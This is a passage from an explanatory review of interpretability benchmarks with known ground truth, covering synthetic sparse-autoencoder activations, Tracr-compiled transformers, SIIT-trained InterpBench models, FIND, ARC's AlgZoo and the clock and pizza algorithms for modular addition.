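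Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on their benchmark transfers to SAEs on real language models. The benchmark's agreement with published results suggests that the synthetic vectors share something important with real activations, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses them to check SAEBench's own tests. But matching results that were already public is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. The family trees may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, which sort general concepts from specific ones. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing rates and strengths, Matryoshka SAEs mostly kept their lead, though standard SAEs had the best MCC when strengths varied widely. They also tested deeper trees but did not test removing them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead depends on having trees at all.

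### Good reconstruction with almost no features recovered

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used simpler data without families or correlations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and let each feature fire independently, with an average of 20 active at once. Their SAEs had a target of 20 active latents out of 3,200, so every feature could have its own latent, which is impossible with the SAEs recommended for SynthSAEBench. For each feature, they recorded the highest cosine similarity with any latent.

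In one version of the data, every feature had the same firing probability, 0.00625. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. It keeps a fixed number of latents for every vector, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit leaves less room for alternative ways of representing the data. TopK's success also shows that the features could be recovered from this data.

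In the other version, features fired with probabilities from about 1 in 16 down to 1 in 316,000, to imitate the many rare features that SAEs find in language models. All four designs explained around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Learning a feature that rarely fires does little to reduce the total reconstruction error that an SAE is trained to minimise.

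These results show that an SAE can explain about 70% of the variance and still miss nearly every feature. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in language models, because the feature directions are packed unusually close together. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.37, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

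Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and ranked Matryoshka last, whereas the benchmark's makers, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ranked it first. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Reconstruction followed the same order. The two papers used different recovery scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but neither paper explains why the rankings of Matryoshka differ. It is too early to say which design recovers planted features best until someone trains all of them under the same settings and computes both scores.

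### The comparison with random baselines

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues had no true features to compare with. They tested instead whether the usual scores fall when part of an SAE is random. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
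- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, with 160 active latents. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from a single latent, and guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

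| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also had one language model describe what makes a latent fire and another use the description to predict when it fires. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

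Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each score, but no single baseline matches fully trained SAEs on every score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

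The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent aligning exactly with a given feature is practically zero, but a partial alignment may be enough to score well. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible cosine with a feature to about 0.31. Under that limit, the scores were 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, still not far below those of the fully trained SAE.

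An SAE with a largely random component can score well, so a high score alone is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the difference in each score.

Frozen versions of TopK also did well on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setting. They may be right, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that. If the scores barely distinguish learned features from random ones, we can't tell from a near tie whether TopK learned any.

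### Features that may not be directions

All of this data represents features as fixed directions that add up. Some features of real networks may instead lie along curves or surfaces, in which case results on synthetic vectors might not apply to them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower-bound test, because a design that fails even when its own assumption holds is unlikely to work on a language model. The benchmark also weakens a common explanation for disappointing SAE results, that a language model's features aren't really linear, because SAEs fall short even on the benchmark's perfectly linear features.

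The reply works only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how much they should correlate and overlap. Random directions could be harder to separate than learned ones, because a trained network might keep features that often occur together further apart. The SAE's width adds to the difficulty, because with four times as many features as latents, minimising reconstruction error encourages each latent to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem for SAE designers to solve. That is reasonable if real SAEs are also too narrow, but a low score may be partly due to the width.

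They go too far in concluding that the bottleneck is the SAEs and not the assumption of linear features. Their results show that SAEs have a problem even when the assumption holds, but language models could also have non-linear features.

The reply also doesn't help with a design that passes, since real activations can have properties that nobody thought to include in the synthetic ones. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different networks. Almost no latents were dead (never fired) on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In AlphaFold3, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from input to input. Before training, a latent with encoder weights *w* receives the signal *w* · μ + *w* · (*x* − μ), where *x* is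 the activation and μ is the average activation. If μ is large enough, the constant first term outweighs the second, and a latent pointing away from μ can't fire on any input. Subtracting μ from the activations beforehand cut the share of latents dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

SynthSAEBench has no such dimensions in its standard configuration. Its only constant term, *b*, has a length of 0.5, while the average activation has a length of 28. An SAE could therefore do well on the benchmark and still lose most of its latents on a network like AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues reproduced the problem with their own synthetic activations, where the number of dead latents rose steadily as they increased the constant offset. Generators can easily include such a complication, but only after someone has discovered it in a real network.

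## Transformers built to run a known program

Synthetic activations contain features but no computation, so researchers can't use them to test tools for finding circuits. Testing those tools requires a network whose circuit researchers already know. They can build one by writing a program and translating it into weights, or by training a network while forcing its parts to behave like the parts of a program.

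### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 around the operations a transformer can perform. Its elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For each position, its select-aggregate operations select a set of positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

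The main example computes, at every position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives each position a 1 if its token is "x" and a 0 otherwise. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

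Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then uses hand-designed templates to translate each operation separately, turning elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate operations into attention heads. Next, it assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

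The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input, with one dimension for each possible token and position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "x a c x", the computation goes as follows:

1. The first attention layer does nothing. It exists only because the architecture has to start with one.
2. The first MLP layer reads the token dimensions and writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the `is_x` dimension.
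3. The second attention layer computes the averages. At "c", it gives a weight of about 1/3 to each of the three positions so far and averages 1, 0 and 0, which makes 1/3. Over the whole input it writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into the `frac_prevs` dimension.
4. The last MLP layer does nothing, and the network outputs the `frac_prevs` dimension.

The circuit is therefore one MLP layer and one attention head, and the program gives the role of each. This provides ground truth for testing both tools that find circuits and tools that explain them. Conmy and colleagues used Tracr models in 2023 to test ACDC, the tool that removes connections one at a time. In 2024, Thurnherr and Scheurer used large language models to write TracrBench, a collection of many more RASP programs for such tests.

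### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

Most weights and activations in a compiled network are exactly zero because each block touches only the few dimensions it needs, whereas trained networks spread their computation over many small weights. A compiled network also has no superposition, since every variable has its own dimensions. Anyone can read the value of `is_x` from one number, so a tool's success at doing so is not evidence that it could find a feature in a trained network. Rotating the residual stream would hide the variables from simple inspection, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, but the variables would still not overlap.

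RASP also limits the programs, because it can't express how language models raise or lower the probabilities of many possible next words. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. They also mention that a tool might fail on compiled models because it depends on something only real models have.

They tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to compress the 14 dimensions into fewer. The training objective rewarded matching the original network's output and its activations after every layer. The fraction program worked as well with six dimensions as with 14. In a version with eight, the matrix had dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need. It also stored the positions in overlapping directions, an example of superposition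 in a network whose features are known.

Compression was less faithful for a second program, which sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The original stores each number's target position by setting one of several dimensions to 1, whereas the compressed network apparently stored it as a single quantity. Even with nearly all its weights frozen, the network no longer followed the program exactly, so the program was no longer an exact ground truth for how the network worked. Training for realism therefore needs a stronger constraint on the mechanism.

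### Training with interchange interventions

An interchange intervention supplies that constraint. It uses a base input *b* and a source input *s*. The researcher runs a model on *s* and records the activation of some component *V*, then runs the model on *b* while replacing *V*'s activation with the recorded one. IntInv(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) is the output of model *M* in the second run. One example is the experiment that inserts activations from a prompt about Italy into a prompt about France.

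The same swap works on a program. Suppose the fraction program runs on the base input "x a c x", but its variable `is_x` is replaced with the value it has on the source input "a a c x". The program then averages 0, 0, 0, 1 and returns 0, 0, 0, 1/4. If an MLP layer in some network computes `is_x`, swapping that layer's activations in the same way should produce the same output.

Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a training method in 2022, called interchange intervention training (IIT). The trainer decides in advance which network components Π(*V*) should implement each program variable *V*. Training then minimises

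Σ Loss(IntInv(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*), IntInv(*L*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*))),

where *H* is the program, *L* is the network, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The loss is small if the network responds to every swap as the program does.

This loss does not constrain the components that have no assigned role. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a program that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit. If the circuit node computes 3*x*, the two spare nodes compute *x* + 2 and −*x*, and the network adds up all three, the output is always right. Swapping the circuit node also gives the right output. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the sum is 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, which is what the program returns for 4. The IIT loss is therefore zero. But swapping the first spare node gives 3 + 6 − 1 = 8, when the correct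 output for the base is 5. A tool that reports the spare nodes as part of the circuit would be right, but it would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

Gupta and colleagues close the gap with a second loss, the strictness loss:

Σ Loss(*y*_b, IntInv(*L*, *b*, *s*, *U*)),

where *U* is a component with no assigned role and *y*_b is the correct output for the base. It penalises the network whenever swapping a spare component changes the answer. They call the combined method strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). A third loss rewards correct outputs without any intervention.

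### How much the strictness loss guarantees

A network with zero strictness loss gives the correct answer after any swap of a single spare component, as long as both inputs come from the task's distribution. On other inputs, the spare components may affect the answer in any way.

They may also contribute a constant. In the example, the nodes could compute 3*x*, 2 and 0. The second node is 2 for every input, so swapping it changes nothing and the strictness loss is zero. Replacing it with its average also changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes the output from 3*x* + 2 to 3*x*.

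Something similar seems to happen in the models that Gupta and colleagues trained. Swapping or mean-ablating a single spare component had almost no effect on the output, but zero-ablating one sometimes had a large effect. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, setting one spare component to zero changed the output on every test input. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable in any model.

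A third gap comes from swapping one component at a time. Two spare attention heads could cover for each other, so that the output changes only when both are swapped. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raised this possibility and changed the training procedure to include each spare component in the swap with 50% probability.

Gupta and colleagues' first models predate this change, and they do much worse when all spare components are ablated at once. On 14 classification tasks, replacing these components with their averages left accuracy between 63% and 100%. On the fraction task, no output stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components together can push any network into unfamiliar states. Even so, the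 "true" circuit scores far from perfectly on sufficiency here, so a tool that optimises sufficiency under mean ablation could select a different one.

Models trained with the change appear sounder. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took ten of them and replaced everything outside the known circuit with activations from other inputs. The circuits still gave the same answer as the whole model in 97% to 100% of cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Geng and colleagues used activations from other inputs instead of averages and chose only classification tasks.

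### The InterpBench models

InterpBench, a collection by Gupta and colleagues, has 86 models. For 85 of them, the program is a compiled Tracr model. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the RASP programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining model implements a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task in the earlier Mary and John example.

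The trained networks have more attention heads per layer than the compiled ones, up to four, so that some heads can be left out of the circuit. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU and continued until the network reached 100% on two measures in the validation data. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps within the circuit after which the network and program agree, and the strict version is the share of swaps outside it that leave the output unchanged. The 16 models in the original evaluation met this standard, and the 69 later ones are at or just below 100% on both measures. On separate test data, the 16 were not quite perfect. In the fraction model, swapping one component outside the circuit still changed the output by 0.05 or more in 9% of cases.

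To check how realistic the SIIT networks were, Gupta and colleagues also trained networks on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the fraction task, they compared the distributions of weights using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from the ordinary network was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one. They then ran ACDC with different thresholds, ablated whatever it rejected and tracked the accuracy. Over five tasks, the results on SIIT networks correlated at 0.80 with those on ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. The circuits in SIIT networks were also harder for ACDC to recover than those in compiled ones.

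These checks show that SIIT networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but not that ordinary training would organise them the same way. Two networks can have the same histogram of weights and completely different circuits. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in SIIT networks were very small, perhaps because training had continued until every swap worked. Several interpretability tools depend on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes.

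### Five circuit-finding tools compared

Gupta and colleagues ran five tools on the 16 models: ACDC, EAP, EAP with integrated gradients, and two forms of subnetwork probing. EAP with integrated gradients averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a model to keep. One form selects nodes (whole components), and the other selects the connections between them.

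Each tool has a setting that controls how many connections it keeps. The score is the area under the ROC curve across all settings, which is roughly the chance that a tool rates a true connection above a false one. The table compares ACDC with the other four tools. The effect size is the chance that ACDC scores higher on a randomly chosen task than the other tool does on another, so 0.5 means no difference.

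| Tool compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in favour of ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

On this larger set of known circuits, ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and node-level subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, on a few tasks with mostly hand-found circuits, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. The evidence that ACDC also beats connection-level subnetwork probing is weak. The effect size of 0.54 is close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and the p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after a standard correction for the ten pairwise tests that Gupta and colleagues ran. On a task that checks whether each word's length is odd or even, every tool except plain EAP did better than ACDC.

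Two features of the test may have favoured ACDC. First, ACDC relies on interventions, while plain EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, which are unusually small in these models. Gupta and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the poor scores, although EAP with integrated gradients did well despite also using gradients. Second, the scoring put node-level probing at a disadvantage. That tool doesn't choose connections, so they counted every connection between two selected nodes as selected, including any that the true circuit doesn't use.

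InterpBench's answer key may omit some connections. When Geng and colleagues converted InterpBench circuits for their own experiments, they found that keeping only the listed connections can leave out contributions that the circuit makes when its components run normally, so they kept every outgoing connection of each circuit component. A tool that correctly reports one of the unlisted connections would lose marks in the original comparison.

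### Small circuits, chosen by hand

The InterpBench models are tiny and each performs one task, while a language model performs many with the same components. Many of the InterpBench tasks are very simple. Later additions include networks that double each number, take its cosine or check whether it is prime, and a single MLP layer can do any of these by looking up the answer. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) annotated 84 circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, and these circuits have 1.94 components on average. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models that were public in 2024 and wrote that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five tasks the most robust, including the fraction task.

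People or GPT-4 chose the programs in InterpBench, and gradient descent might have found other solutions without that constraint. The strictness loss also discourages backup components, which ordinary language models probably have in large numbers, so a tool that misses redundant heads could still score perfectly. The ground truth only goes down to whole attention heads, so it can't be used to check a tool's claims about what happens inside a head.

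Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that tools that fail on it will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art models. This claim is too strong for gradient-based tools, because the small gradients in the benchmark's models could cause failures that would not occur on other models. It is more reasonable for tools that depend only on interventions.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to enlarge the collection with 30 more TracrBench programs. One program didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. SIIT evidently doesn't work on every program Tracr can compile. If the programs that failed were mostly harder ones, benchmarks made this way will over-represent easy ones.

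### Several tasks in one network

InterpBench can't test sparse autoencoders well, because a network with one small task has too few features to need superposition. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fix this by training several known circuits into the same network, so that the circuits would have to share MLP layers. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

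The researchers designed programs for four tasks by hand. The first checks whether brackets balance, and the second checks whether a string has more opening than closing brackets. The third removes adjacent duplicates from a string, and the fourth removes every token that has appeared before. Each program first had to work in its own network. To combine them, they put a token at the start of every input to indicate the task, and assigned a spare attention head to read it. The circuits share MLP layers but have separate attention heads.

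If a swap gives the network a task token from a letter task while it is working on brackets, the program has to process symbols it has no rule for. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such symbols with random ones from the right vocabulary. Almost every random string of brackets is unbalanced, so a network can be about 99% accurate by always answering "unbalanced". The researchers mixed in balanced strings and strings that fail for different reasons, so that swapping one part of the computation would often change the answer.

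Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained the models well enough to publish them, but ran out of time before checking whether any neurons were polysemantic or training SAEs on the activations. Two circuits that share an MLP layer might not share neurons, since each could use its own part of the layer. They also noticed that if an SAE fails to find the expected features, either the SAE missed them or SIIT didn't put them there. The program determines which component carries a variable, but not how the component represents it. Before concluding that the SAE failed, researchers would have to confirm that the variable has a direction at all, for example by training a probe and intervening along the direction it finds.

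### Newer uses of known circuits

Researchers have since used these methods for more than ranking circuit-finding tools. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of mainly ordinary language models, Mueller and colleagues used SIIT to train a network on the indirect-object task. Because they knew the network's circuit, they could report what share of the connections a tool identifies are correct and what share of the correct connections it finds. The network has only six layers with four attention heads each, but the final training run took 70 hours on one H100 GPU, far longer than training took for most InterpBench models.

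*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses SIIT to train networks to implement several different programs for the same task. The networks for each program vary from two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Some pairs of networks therefore share a mechanism despite looking different, while others give the same answers by different mechanisms. Researchers can use these pairs to test whether a method can tell when two networks work in the same way, which nobody could score on ordinary models.

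Khan and colleagues tested whether language models can explain a circuit that has already been found. Using the RASP programs behind 84 InterpBench models, they described what each of the 163 circuit components does and gave it one of five role labels. An "aggregator", for example, combines information across positions. They then gave an agent the circuit and example inputs and outputs. The agent inspects a component, proposes a role, writes code to test the proposal by intervention, and tries again if the test fails.

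With four different language models running the agent, it chose the right label for 67% to 79% of the components, but a simple rule might get 64% right. The rule would call every attention head an aggregator and every MLP layer a "mapper", the most common label. The 64% figure assumes that heads are always aggregators or "routers" and that MLP layers always have one of the other three labels, as the numbers of labels and components suggest. The written descriptions are a better test. Their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.25 for Qwen-3-Coder to 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four models under test. Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two judgements each time, partly to limit any bias of a model towards its own answers. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses but went wrong when testing them. Only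 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded.

The agent also had to say what the whole circuit does, and the best model was right in 83% of cases. An agent might guess many of these tasks from the examples alone, so this score is weaker evidence that it understood the internals. Khan and colleagues did leave out the indirect-object task, because language models may have read about its circuit.

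Geng and colleagues used known circuits to test faithfulness, a score that many tools try to maximize when they search for a circuit. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the whole model's when the activations outside the circuit are replaced with activations from elsewhere. The researchers took ten InterpBench circuits and made altered copies of the same size by exchanging some components. They then checked how often faithfulness was higher for the copy that reproduced the model's answers less well on new inputs.

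This happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task, when the replacement activations came from other inputs, and in 8% to 70% when the replacements were zeros. On a task that swaps neighbouring numbers, faithfulness with zeros ranked an altered circuit above the true one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average than the true one.

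The results with zeros are partly expected, because SIIT's strictness loss lets spare components contribute constants, and setting those components to zero removes the constants. Geng and colleagues also used swaps between inputs to judge which circuit was better, and SIIT trains for that same intervention. But zeros gave misleading scores on some ordinary language models too, including in 53% of pairs for a circuit that compares years.

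### Known functions without a network

Some tools describe in words what a single component does, rather than looking for circuits. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests them on more than 2,000 functions that imitate such components. Most are ordinary code, such as a mathematical formula or a rule that reverses a word. Others use a language model to imitate a neuron that responds to a topic like road transport, or to look up a fact. Some functions include exceptions. For example, one returns the capital of every country except those in South America. The tool can choose inputs and see outputs, but there are no internals to inspect.

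For formulas and word rules, the tool writes code, and the benchmark compares the code's outputs with the function's. For descriptions in words, a language model reads the description and has to pick the real function's behaviour out of three examples, so guessing scores about 33%. An agent based on GPT-4 was the best at working without prepared examples, but Schwettmann and colleagues report that it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often got the general behaviour right but missed exceptions. The scoring method made a large difference on word rules, where GPT-4's descriptions passed 82% of the multiple-choice tests but its code reproduced only 23% of the functions.

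GPT-4's score on topic neurons rose from 56% to 89% when it started with a few relevant examples. Without them, the agent tended to try common words such as "apple" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to, say, spiders. A tool that describes real neurons would face the same difficulty if it had to choose its own inputs. FIND is an easy way to test how well a tool chooses inputs, but a good score doesn't show that the tool can work out what a component contributes to the rest of a network.

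## Small trained networks whose answer comes from mathematics

Researchers can train a network in the ordinary way, rather than forcing it to implement a chosen circuit, and then work out the ground truth mathematically. This only works if the network is small enough or the task regular enough.

### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, during a debate about whether interpretability should aim to understand tiny models fully or large ones partially. The collection covers four simple algorithmic tasks, and its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

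They have spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a short list of values called the hidden state. After the last number, the network gives each position a score, called a logit, and the position with the highest logit is its answer.

The smallest network of this type reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has two hidden values, *u* and *v*, which start at zero. ARC's researchers wrote a perfect version by hand. On reading a number *x*, it replaces *u* with ReLU(−*u* + *v* + *x*) and *v* with ReLU(*u* − *v* − *x*). The final logits are *u* − *v* for the first position and *v* − *u* for the second. On the input (3, 1), the computation goes as follows:

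1. Reading 3 gives ReLU(3) and ReLU(−3), so the hidden state is (3, 0).
2. Reading 1 gives ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) and ReLU(3 − 0 − 1), so the hidden state is (0, 2).
3. The logits are 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

For any inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the logits come out as *x*₂ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the smaller number always wins.

The trained version has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less tidy. It makes about one error in 13,000 on normally distributed inputs. To explain this error rate, ARC's researchers looked at the second logit minus the first, which should be positive exactly when *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂. The plane of inputs divides into six wedges around the origin, and in each wedge the difference equals *a*₁*x*₁ − *a*₂*x*₂ for some positive coefficients *a*₁ and *a*₂.

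In four of the wedges, any gap between the coefficients pushes the output toward the right answer. In the other two, which contain the nearly equal inputs, the coefficients match to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). If *a*₁ is larger by that amount, the difference on the input (1, 1.0003) is proportional to 1.0005 − 1.0003, which is positive, so the network wrongly picks the second position.

The line where the network switches its answer is therefore tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian from the line where the inputs are equal. The network is wrong between these two lines, in a thin sliver on each side of the origin. Together the slivers cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle's 2π, or one part in about 13,000. A pair of normally distributed inputs is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so this is also the error rate.

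### Two yardsticks for an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of the network's performance that must come from reasoning about the weights, not from trying out examples. The error-rate calculation is one of these "mechanistic estimates". ARC judges them in two ways.

One way to judge an estimate of a network's accuracy is by its squared error for a given amount of compute. The baseline is random sampling, which runs the network on many inputs and counts the errors. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match the precision that the wedge analysis reaches in a handful of operations. Since an estimate for a single network can be close by luck, ARC recommends averaging over networks trained from different random seeds or, to use less compute, over copies with noise added to their weights.

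The other yardstick, surprise accounting, counts in bits how much coincidence remains after the explanation. One bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss. An explanation is charged for every fact that someone had to look up in the weights, and for anything about the accuracy that is still surprising afterwards. For the two-number network, the bill is as follows:

| Fact checked | Bits |
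|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| A match to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The strictest standard in *AlgZoo* is full understanding, which ARC defines as a total no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Its researchers find it plausible that this number is also about 40, but they did not measure it.

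Checking every wedge becomes infeasible for longer sequences because the number of pieces grows exponentially. The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but they are less certain that they fully understand the network.

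Predicting accuracy is a practical test for tools because anyone can measure a small network's accuracy by sampling, even if nobody understands the network. But a tool that returns features or a circuit can't be scored this way until someone turns its findings into a prediction. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### What remains unexplained in 432 parameters

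The largest network that ARC discusses in detail takes ten numbers as input, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons approximately compute. One computes the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Another computes how much the most recent number raised that maximum. The other three each compute a maximum minus the most recent number. One of these uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, another leaves out the second most recent number, and the last leaves out the third most recent.

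It helps in this task to compute the maximum of the sequence with each number left out in turn. In the sequence 4, 9, 7, the maximum is still 9 without the 4 or the 7, but it is 7 without the 9. The number whose removal lowers the maximum is the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons, computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

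The analysis has not shown that the trained network works this way. The network has only 16 hidden neurons, but most of the 11 unexplained ones have dense connections that are hard to untangle, and most of the 16 have no established counterpart in the hand-built version. The descriptions of the other five neurons are approximate, and nobody has calculated how the approximation errors add up, so the analysis doesn't explain why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 85%. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

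Researchers can therefore check a tool's claims about five neurons against an independent analysis, but they have no ground truth for the rest. The difficulty also shows that even a few hundred weights are too many for mathematics to supply the full ground truth.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

A task with a regular mathematical structure can make a larger network understandable. The best-known example is a transformer that learned modular addition by representing numbers as angles. Later work showed that training can also produce other algorithms for this task.

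On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The "clock" algorithm does this with multiplication, using identities such as

cos(θ*ₐ* + θ*_b*) = cos θ*ₐ* cos θ*_b* − sin θ*ₐ* sin θ*_b*,

where θ*ₐ* and θ*_b* are the angles of the two numbers. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(θ*ₐ* + θ*_b* − θ*_c*), which is highest for the correct one. Trained networks do this on several circles at once, with the numbers going round each circle at a different speed.

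In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described networks that use a different method, the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two positions instead of multiplying them. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210 degrees, halfway out from the centre. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. Both midpoints are therefore on one line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that sums to 2, so the network only needs to recognise the line. The lines for different sums divide the disc like cuts through a pizza.

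This method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The pizza score for an answer is |cos((θ*ₐ* − θ*_b*)/2)| cos(θ*ₐ* + θ*_b* − θ*_c*), which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart. Researchers usually train these networks on a clock with a prime number of hours, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer on another.

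Both algorithms can give the right answer on every input. One way to tell them apart is that the network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers only when it uses the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the random starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

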